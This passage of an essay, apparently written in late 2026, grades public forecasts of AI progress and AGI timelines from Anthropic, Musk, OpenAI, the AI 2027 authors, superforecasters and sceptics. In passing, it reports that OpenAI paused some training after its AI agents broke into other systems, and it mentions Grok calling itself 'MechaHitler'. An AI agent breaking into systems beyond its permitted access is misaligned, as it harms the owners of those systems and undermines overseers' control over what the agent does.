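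Amodei has restated the forecast since then. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away. In June, he tied the forecast to AI's scaling laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Scaling laws are the pattern by which AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power.

| Statement | Words about timing | Hedge | Dates implied |
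|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 2024 | "as early as 2026" | "could"; might take "much longer" | 2026 at the earliest |
| Website, March 2025 | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Only "expect" | By about mid-2027 |
| Submission, March 2025 | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "could" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
| Essay, January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | "could"; might be "considerably further out" | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
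| Essay, June 2026 | "only a year or two longer" | "likely", if scaling laws continue | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

In January 2026 Amodei introduced his forecast of "1–2 years away" with "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", as though it were unchanged, but his earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027. A relative date moves later every time someone repeats it, and readers won't notice unless they work out the year. The change could be honest, since medians tend to move later as time passes without AGI. But Amodei has not published a median, so nobody can tell whether his moved by the right amount.

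News coverage dropped some of the hedges. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the January essay as resting on Amodei's "strong belief" that the world would face powerful AI "within a year or two".

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the view it had published in March. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The shift from early 2027 to this later date could simply reflect the passage of time. Suppose that in March 2025 someone gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of July 2027, with the same chance each month if it hadn't already arrived. If it still hadn't arrived by May 2026, they should give it a 55% chance by the end of 2028, which is close to Clark's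 figure, and only a 29% chance by the original deadline. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ. An AI could train its successor without matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

### Greenblatt's monthly milestones

Greenblatt set July 2027 as the deadline after which he would call Anthropic's prediction false if it hadn't come true. To test it sooner, he worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right.

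He started from the AI 2027 scenario, where he judged that something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. Anthropic's date was about six months earlier than that, and he thought real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. To arrive in March 2027, events would have to take about 60% as long as they do in the story. This gave him a timetable:

| Month | What would have to be true at the leading company |
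|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, with AI usually completing two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, with AI usually completing tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
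| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like March 2026 in the table, mainly because of METR's trend in time horizons. Extended to the end of 2026, the trend gave AI a 50% chance of completing 16-hour tasks and an 80% chance of completing 3-hour tasks. That was a long way from automating all engineering, and he thought real work inside a company would be harder than METR's tasks.

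Greenblatt thought AI would speed up its own development too late to break the trend. He estimated that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large came roughly once a decade. After AI had automated engineering, reaching powerful AI might take another one to four years.

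He had more sympathy for a simpler argument. In the eighteen months to late 2025, AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate it fully. This made him less certain, but he still thought 6% was about right.

As of December 2026, it's hard to say whether progress is keeping to his timetable. The AI 2027 team inferred from METR's report that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, progress speeds up that much when engineers work ten times as fast, which would put Anthropic ahead of the September milestone. Tadepalli estimated a speed-up of 1.3 for OpenAI's researchers, which falls short of even the March milestone. The conversion is approximate, and METR's figures cover more than engineering, but the gap between the two estimates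 is far too large for that to explain.

Greenblatt had expected it to be fairly clear by the end of 2026 that Anthropic would be wrong, which now looks too confident. He had also said in advance that if progress in June 2026 matched the timetable, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%, so meeting the early milestones on time would not have made him expect the last one.

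The period the forecast covers has now begun. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but allowed Anthropic until the end of June. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI surpassing people "in domain after domain". Neither remark is a judgment on the forecast, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said what would count as a miss.

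People will probably argue about the definition. Amodei's original description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, writing "extremely good novels" and working at 10 to 100 times human speed in millions of copies. A system could easily do some of these and not others. Anthropic could also blame its decision to delay training its next model until January for a missed forecast, but in March 2025 it stated no exception for slowdowns, and the AI 2027 team estimates that the delay sets progress back by only a few days.

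### Whose code did AI write?

Amodei has also made a prediction whose deadline has passed. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the prediction came true depends on that.

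| Whose code | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | September 2025 | Failed |
| Code that Anthropic's staff added to its shared codebase | September 2025 | Probably failed, since AI wrote a majority but apparently not 90% |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts that people use once | September 2025 | Possibly true, since AI's share of such scripts was higher |
| Code for Anthropic's products | January 2026 | True, but about four months late |
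| Code at major AI companies | June 2026 | "Most", according to Amodei, which might mean 60% or 95% |

The two middle results for September 2025 are based on what Greenblatt knew that autumn. He concluded that the prediction had not come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades public predictions, also lists it as missed. The case for "late" is based on a January 2026 Axios report that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

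The fairest verdict is that the forecast failed, because most people who hear "the code" in a public talk will think of code in general. There doesn't seem to be a reliable current figure for AI's share of all the world's code. Amodei himself claimed only "most of the code at major AI companies" in June 2026, nine months after the last date he had given for 90%. If he meant code at Anthropic, though, he was much closer than anyone who expected the change to take a decade.

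The dispute has limited bearing on AGI, because the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it helps. When AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, staff there reported working only 20–40% faster. Greenblatt therefore thought that the prediction would have revealed little about powerful AI even if it had come true. He was interested in it mainly because he knew of no other prediction by Anthropic about the steps toward powerful AI.

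### Musk moves from 2025 to 2027

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said his "guess" was that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, recorded the words at the time in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote on X that AI would "be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level "by the end of next year", leaving out only work that involves "shaping atoms".

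Musk's date moved by two years in 28 months. That is not suspiciously fast, since a forecaster who assumed a constant monthly chance of AGI would have moved their median by 28 months over the same period. Musk may have given other dates in between. Sector M31 (2026), a podcast, describes him as moving first to 2026 and then to the end of 2026 or 2027, though this is a loose paraphrase.

Oddly, Musk became more confident after missing. He dropped the words "guess" and "probably", and "anything digital" is on its face a broader claim than being smarter than any one person. If "probably" meant 70% in 2024, the miss favours a rival who had said 5% by about 3 to 1. A forecaster in that position needs new evidence to become more confident again.

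Musk's post contains no such evidence and does not mention his earlier date. Marcus describes the date as "quietly" pushed back and cites no explanation from Musk either. Musk could easily have explained the change, because he had supported his 2024 forecast by saying that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing tenfold every six to nine months. He could now say whether the hardware grew more slowly than that or turned out to matter less.

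None of this shows that Musk's new forecast is bad. The AI 2027 authors give a 35–65% chance of AGI, a similar milestone, before 2028. Musk's new wording is also easier to test than his old one, because a single digital task at which AI is not superhuman would refute it. The problem is that he revised his forecast without mentioning that the old one had missed, so people can't learn from the miss.

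In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) directs much of his criticism at journalists, who he says usually report a chief executive's predictions without asking how the last one turned out. His example is an article in *The Information* that repeated Musk's forecasts about humanoid robots without evaluating them. He wants technology reporters to examine track records and question motives, as political reporters do, and he praises Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker* for challenging Musk and Altman.

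He is right that reporters could do this easily, since one sentence is enough to tell readers that Musk had earlier given the end of 2025. The contrast with AI 2027 is also awkward for the press. Some newspapers wrote about a retreat when its authors announced longer timelines and gave reasons, whereas Musk could present a later date as just his latest prediction.

### OpenAI grades its research intern

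On 28 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting to define what an automated researcher means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

OpenAI's leaders hedged both dates strongly. Altman wrote that the company "may totally fail at this goal", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt could not tell how far the dates were predictions and how far they were only goals. The difference matters for scoring because a company can set a goal that it expects to miss, and it can also put more effort into reaching a goal because it has announced it.

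OpenAI at first described the intern loosely, saying in October 2025 that it would be "capable of significantly accelerating researchers' work", according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*. By March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks had been public for six months, so OpenAI did not invent it after seeing the results. "Under human direction" is weaker than "autonomous", although it fits the ordinary meaning of "intern".

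OpenAI published a good deal of evidence, which Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular". By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort from agents (AI systems that work through tasks by themselves) for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. But these figures mostly measure use. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

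The post's figures on success are more relevant. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. This does not refute OpenAI's claim, since an intern may also need help with a day's work, but it suggests that in mid-2026 OpenAI was well short of Greenblatt's September milestone for Anthropic's forecast, which was that AI would usually complete engineering tasks many months long.

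Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. The result may still be right, and OpenAI didn't need to blame a missed date on the two-week pause in some of its training after its agents broke into other systems. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements, and a different definition might have produced a different result. OpenAI has kept March 2028 as its date for the full researcher, which leaves it about fifteen months to publish a stricter definition and name someone else to apply it.

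Altman's less formal forecasts are harder to check. AI Forecast Ledger lists his forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. According to OpenAI's figures, agents' total running time in its research organisation did not exceed human working time until about June 2026, so the forecast was probably too early even on a generous reading that counts only OpenAI.

In an interview published around the start of September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he hadn't thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, and added, "Now I think it may happen." Altman openly admits that he changed his mind, which Musk did not do in his post. But he gives no date, and "may" covers almost any probability. Marcus objects that thirteen months earlier Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. That strong claim doesn't contradict the interview, because someone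 can think AI has reached PhD level without expecting superintelligence soon.

### How the records compare

| | Precision | Explanation of changes | Who has graded the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amodei | A detailed description of powerful AI, but several versions of the date and no probability except Clark's | Later essays imply later dates without saying so | Outsiders, on the 90% prediction; nobody yet, on powerful AI |
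| Musk | A clear deadline and a sweeping claim, without a probability | None in the post that gave the new date | Outsiders |
| OpenAI and Altman | A month for each target, with a definition that became clearer later | The targets haven't moved; Altman announced his new view of superintelligence but gave no date | OpenAI, on the research intern |

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is the most precise of these claims and the only one that the company behind it has declared a success. It is also the least ambitious, and reaching it reveals little about when AGI will arrive. A company can build a good record by choosing targets like this, and readers who compare only success rates will give it credit for doing so.

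All three companies have a commercial interest in short timelines, which can attract investors, customers and staff. Marcus goes further about Musk, saying that Musk's errors are "invariably" in the direction that raises his share prices and asking why Musk would stop while this works. A long run of errors in one direction is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias comes from salesmanship or sincere optimism. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to found AI companies, so their forecasts would probably be short even without a commercial incentive.

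Critics can also attribute almost anything a company says to self-interest. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the training delay in November. A cynic who thinks Amodei predicts fast progress to please investors could now say he delayed training to please them too. Better evidence of motive would be a private forecast that differed from the public one, or dates that moved whenever the company needed money. Even without such evidence, critics can fairly ask Musk why his date changed and ask Anthropic which of its March 2025 sentences it stands by.

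## How short and long timelines have scored so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by the end of 2027, but dozens of smaller forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and how much money it would make, which people with short timelines can cite in their favor. People with long timelines can cite several famous predictions that AI would soon replace workers, which have failed.

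### The AI 2027 authors' grades

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo scored AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving at the scenario's speed and 0.5 means half that speed. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so by this rough calculation the multiplier is about a third.

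The overall figure of 65% averages the categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that most of their uncertainty was about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and that they could measure capability directly. That is a sensible reason not to let computing power dominate the average.

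Dividing the scenario's timings by the estimated pace of progress gives new dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Its estimate of the pace then rose to 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

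The individual results are more informative than the average:

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

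On SWE-bench, AI made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The team called its August result on public salience (how important people think AI is) its biggest error.

METR's time horizons look either on schedule or well behind, depending on which version of the AI 2027 team's April 2025 forecast they are compared with. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both comparisons, using time horizons at an 80% success rate. Growth was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, chosen from runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, as they do in the story. This is the better test of the model. But the graph that the team originally published contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve predicted, which is the fairer comparison for judging what the team told its readers.

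The grade for AI's effect on research is even less stable, because nobody measures that effect directly. In February the team judged the effect to be behind the scenario's pace, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 roughly matched its old estimate for the start of the scenario. Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of the scenario. That change came partly from real progress and partly from a new source that used a different method.

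Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, though judging these gave them more discretion. They had written that coding AIs would take instructions through workplace chat apps such as Slack, and they counted this as right in spirit, although they didn't think people were using AI that way very much. They had also predicted an end to incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, but xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users didn't deliberately prompt. Users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour, so Lifland and Kokotajlo left open whether the incident counted. They admitted that another prediction, about how companies train models to follow rules, was already true when they published it.

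A reader commented that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether its AIs share human goals until something goes badly wrong. Those claims matter most to the story's ending, and a pace multiplier does not measure them.

### Forecasters with short and long timelines on the same questions

Grading one scenario can't show whether people with longer timelines would have done better. That comparison requires both groups to answer the same questions, as they did in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. In it, 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI 2027 team, reports the results. AI Digest found most respondents through X and its newsletter, and they were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply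 than people by 2030.

| Question | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
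| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on the whole. Among the tests, the Cybench forecast was furthest off, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was off by nearly half, and an outdated starting figure explains only some of this error. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents often expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew about 4.8 times.

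Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. If short timelines came from a better understanding of AI progress, one might have expected the first group to do better.

Respondents with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher scores, but Epoch AI points out that people can have different timelines without disagreeing about test scores. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about what a high benchmark score means. Someone can expect AI to do very well on every test in the table and still think it will be a long way from replacing a researcher. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real researchers work on many things at once in very large codebases.

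### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. They have usually underestimated how fast AI would progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an early example, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all the forecasters had thought it unlikely that AI would do as well as it did on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters working for the forecasting company Hypermind were furthest off. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

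The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, allows a larger comparison. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to get answers. On four AI questions, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

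| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the other group did. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, and someone who underestimated that would have missed on every question. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the outcomes were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

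Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters seem to have been sceptical about new technologies in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

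Individual participants from both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. That comparison is a little unfair, since many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. But on AI, a forecaster who ignored the details and extended the recent trend would often have done better than one who looked for reasons progress would slow.

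The same institute now runs a regular panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts as well as superforecasters and the public. Its early results look similar. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that AI would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

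Panellists also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The institute plans to find out which panellists were most accurate on questions like this and what else they believe.

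Some of the panel's results will be hard to score. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should have answered 23%. The institute would then have reported a 23% chance of something the panellist thought would not happen.

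### The unsolved maths problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

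The researchers' median was off by 28 years. We can't tell from a median alone how surprised they should be, since someone with a median of 2054 could still have given a 10% chance to 2026. Todd, who writes about AGI and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of it by 2030, did give a probability, 7% by December 2027, which Todd calls "woefully off". One reason was that Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

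At least one public figure, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, correctly predicted in July 2025 that there would be rapid progress of this kind. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus is right that journalists should ask Musk about his old predictions, and they could also ask Marcus about his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast.

The survey respondents' error about mathematics is strong evidence that AI researchers as a group don't know how fast their field is moving, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check whether a proof is correct and developers can train on the result. A researcher could fairly answer that they had been wrong about mathematics but not about plumbing, management or nursing. They would then need to say which kinds of office work are more like mathematics and which are more like nursing.

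### Who was too slow, and by how much

Todd's October 2026 article compares how several groups' forecasts of AI progress held up over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders mostly expected it to be faster than it was, though in Todd's view only by a little. When company leaders predicted something within six months, a listener would have done well to expect it to take between six and eighteen.

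| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

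Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most panellists', so the typical panellist missed by more. Respondents to the AI Digest survey did much better on FrontierMath. More than half a year before Todd joined the panel and made these forecasts, they forecast 40% by the end of 2025. This is some evidence in favour of people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast, although those among them with longer timelines did just as well.

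Todd gives two reasons for predicting progress that was too slow. First, AI had started improving faster in 2024, but it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI then stayed on the faster trend. Second, Todd projected low scores by addition, when they often grow by multiplication. A rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% may soon become 20%, while adding the same two percentage points gives only 12%.

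"Only a little" is generous to the company leaders, since a six-month forecast that takes eighteen months to come true has taken three times as long as promised. For AGI, it matters a great deal whether forecasts run late by up to a year or take up to three times as long as predicted. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI in about two years. A year's delay would move that to early 2028, but tripling the wait would move it to 2031. Todd's evidence covers only eighteen months, which is too short to show which kind of error to expect.

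Todd also ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, citing the 70–90% pace. That figure comes from the scenario's own authors, so it is not an independent endorsement. Todd adds a useful outside comparison, which shows that the scenario's revenue forecast was too low, even though people had attacked it as hype. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

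Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster who expected test scores to rise too slowly could therefore still have been right about the effects most people would notice.

### Public ledgers give a different picture

AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression to Todd's. As of 4 September 2026, the site listed eleven forecasts. Five had come due, and only one had come true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four all overestimated AI: Amodei's on code, Musk's on AI smarter than any person, Altman's on agents joining the workforce, and a 2016 remark about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

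The two pictures differ mainly because they include different forecasts. The ledger's stated aim is to collect the "loudest" public predictions, and people get attention by predicting something extreme. Todd mostly uses survey medians, which leave out the extremes. The ledger has only five results, so adding three more forecasts like the Olympiad one would raise its success rate from 20% to 50%, and nobody can say what the right mix of forecasts is.

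The ledger's verdict on Hinton also shows how much the grading rule matters. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger graded this on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth counts against his advice about training, but it doesn't test his prediction that AI would read scans better than people. The ledger publishes its rule, its evidence and a dated history of each verdict, so readers can apply a different rule.

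Other graders have limited their own discretion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Its author judged three of eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to call. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade in importance. The author also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes a grade harder to defend if that evidence appears.

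*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* deals with a different problem, which is that forecasters can improve their record by predicting the obvious. It grades the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means people already knew it and 5 means no trend pointed to it. The evaluator found the predictions very impressive. But the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some grades changed after a conversation with Lifland, who later wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Difficulty is also easy to misjudge in hindsight, because a prediction that came true tends to look obvious.

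### A sceptic's record

People who predict that AI will stall should face the same test. Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry, made a clear prediction in the summer of 2024 that proved wrong. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes him as saying that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and he added that it could not do much more than it was already doing.

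In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked many more of Zitron's predictions. Luu had previously found most of the famous futurists' predictions wrong too, so this was not an attack by an AI enthusiast. To avoid picking only the silliest predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions regardless of whether they had come true, then read the posts and discarded the predictions that nobody could test. Nearly all the remaining predictions that had come due were wrong.

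In November 2024, for example, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, Microsoft's 17% and Google's 15%, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline.

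Luu left out one apparent failure. A Reddit user had listed Zitron as predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu thought this prediction was nearly empty, since a company that spends more than it earns has few other options, so Luu gave Zitron neither credit nor blame for it.

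Luu expects the audit to contain errors and has already corrected one that came from confusing two OpenAI models. Luu also estimates from Zitron's language that Zitron was more than 99.9999% confident in some of his claims, although Zitron gave no such numbers. People read probability words very differently, so this estimate is unreliable, but the predictions were still wrong if Zitron was more than 50% confident in them.

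Zitron wrote afterwards that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", but stood by his prediction that the AI bubble would burst. According to Luu, he then made fewer dated claims and more open-ended ones. Some of his supporters say that he isn't wrong, just early. This is the "off on timing" defence that Tetlock's experts used, and a sceptic who uses it needs to give a new date as much as Musk does.

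Zitron's failed predictions are only weak evidence against some other sceptics. He predicted that AI would stop improving and that the companies behind it were in trouble. Erdil, for example, predicts neither but still expects AGI to take decades.

### Older forecasts of human-level AI

According to Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected decades of predictions about human-level AI and found that people usually placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. This is some evidence that forecasters were guessing, though critics often take it as proof that AGI is always twenty years away. But a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year will also keep naming a date the same distance ahead. Recent short-timeline forecasts don't fit the pattern, because they put AGI much less than 15 years away.

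A more detailed forecast erred in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model called Bio Anchors. It used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power AI would need to match people, then estimated when someone could afford that much. It put the date around 2050. In a 2026 post-mortem, which a reader quoted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades, Scott Alexander found that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper.

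The large error was in how quickly algorithms would become more efficient and so need less computing power. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but it grew about 200%. Over five years, that multiplies efficiency by 243 instead of by less than 4. Her estimate came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she was least sure about.

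A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had determined the answer in advance. The commenter argued that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, something else in the model would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that the study was the only one available at the time and that even rounding its figure up would have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra had later shortened her timelines by changing about five other things, so the model could have been adjusted elsewhere. Neither could prove the point. Critics have made the same accusation about AI 2027's model, but they suspect a bias towards early dates.

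Cotra's long-range model went wrong because of one number, but she later came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, which asked for predictions about AI over the next year. This mixed record makes it hard to judge her overall as a forecaster.

### From test scores to an AGI date

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, including ones caused by AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With so few questions, many of them not about AI, the comparison could easily have missed a modest link. Still, it gives no support for choosing an AGI date by copying the most accurate forecasters.

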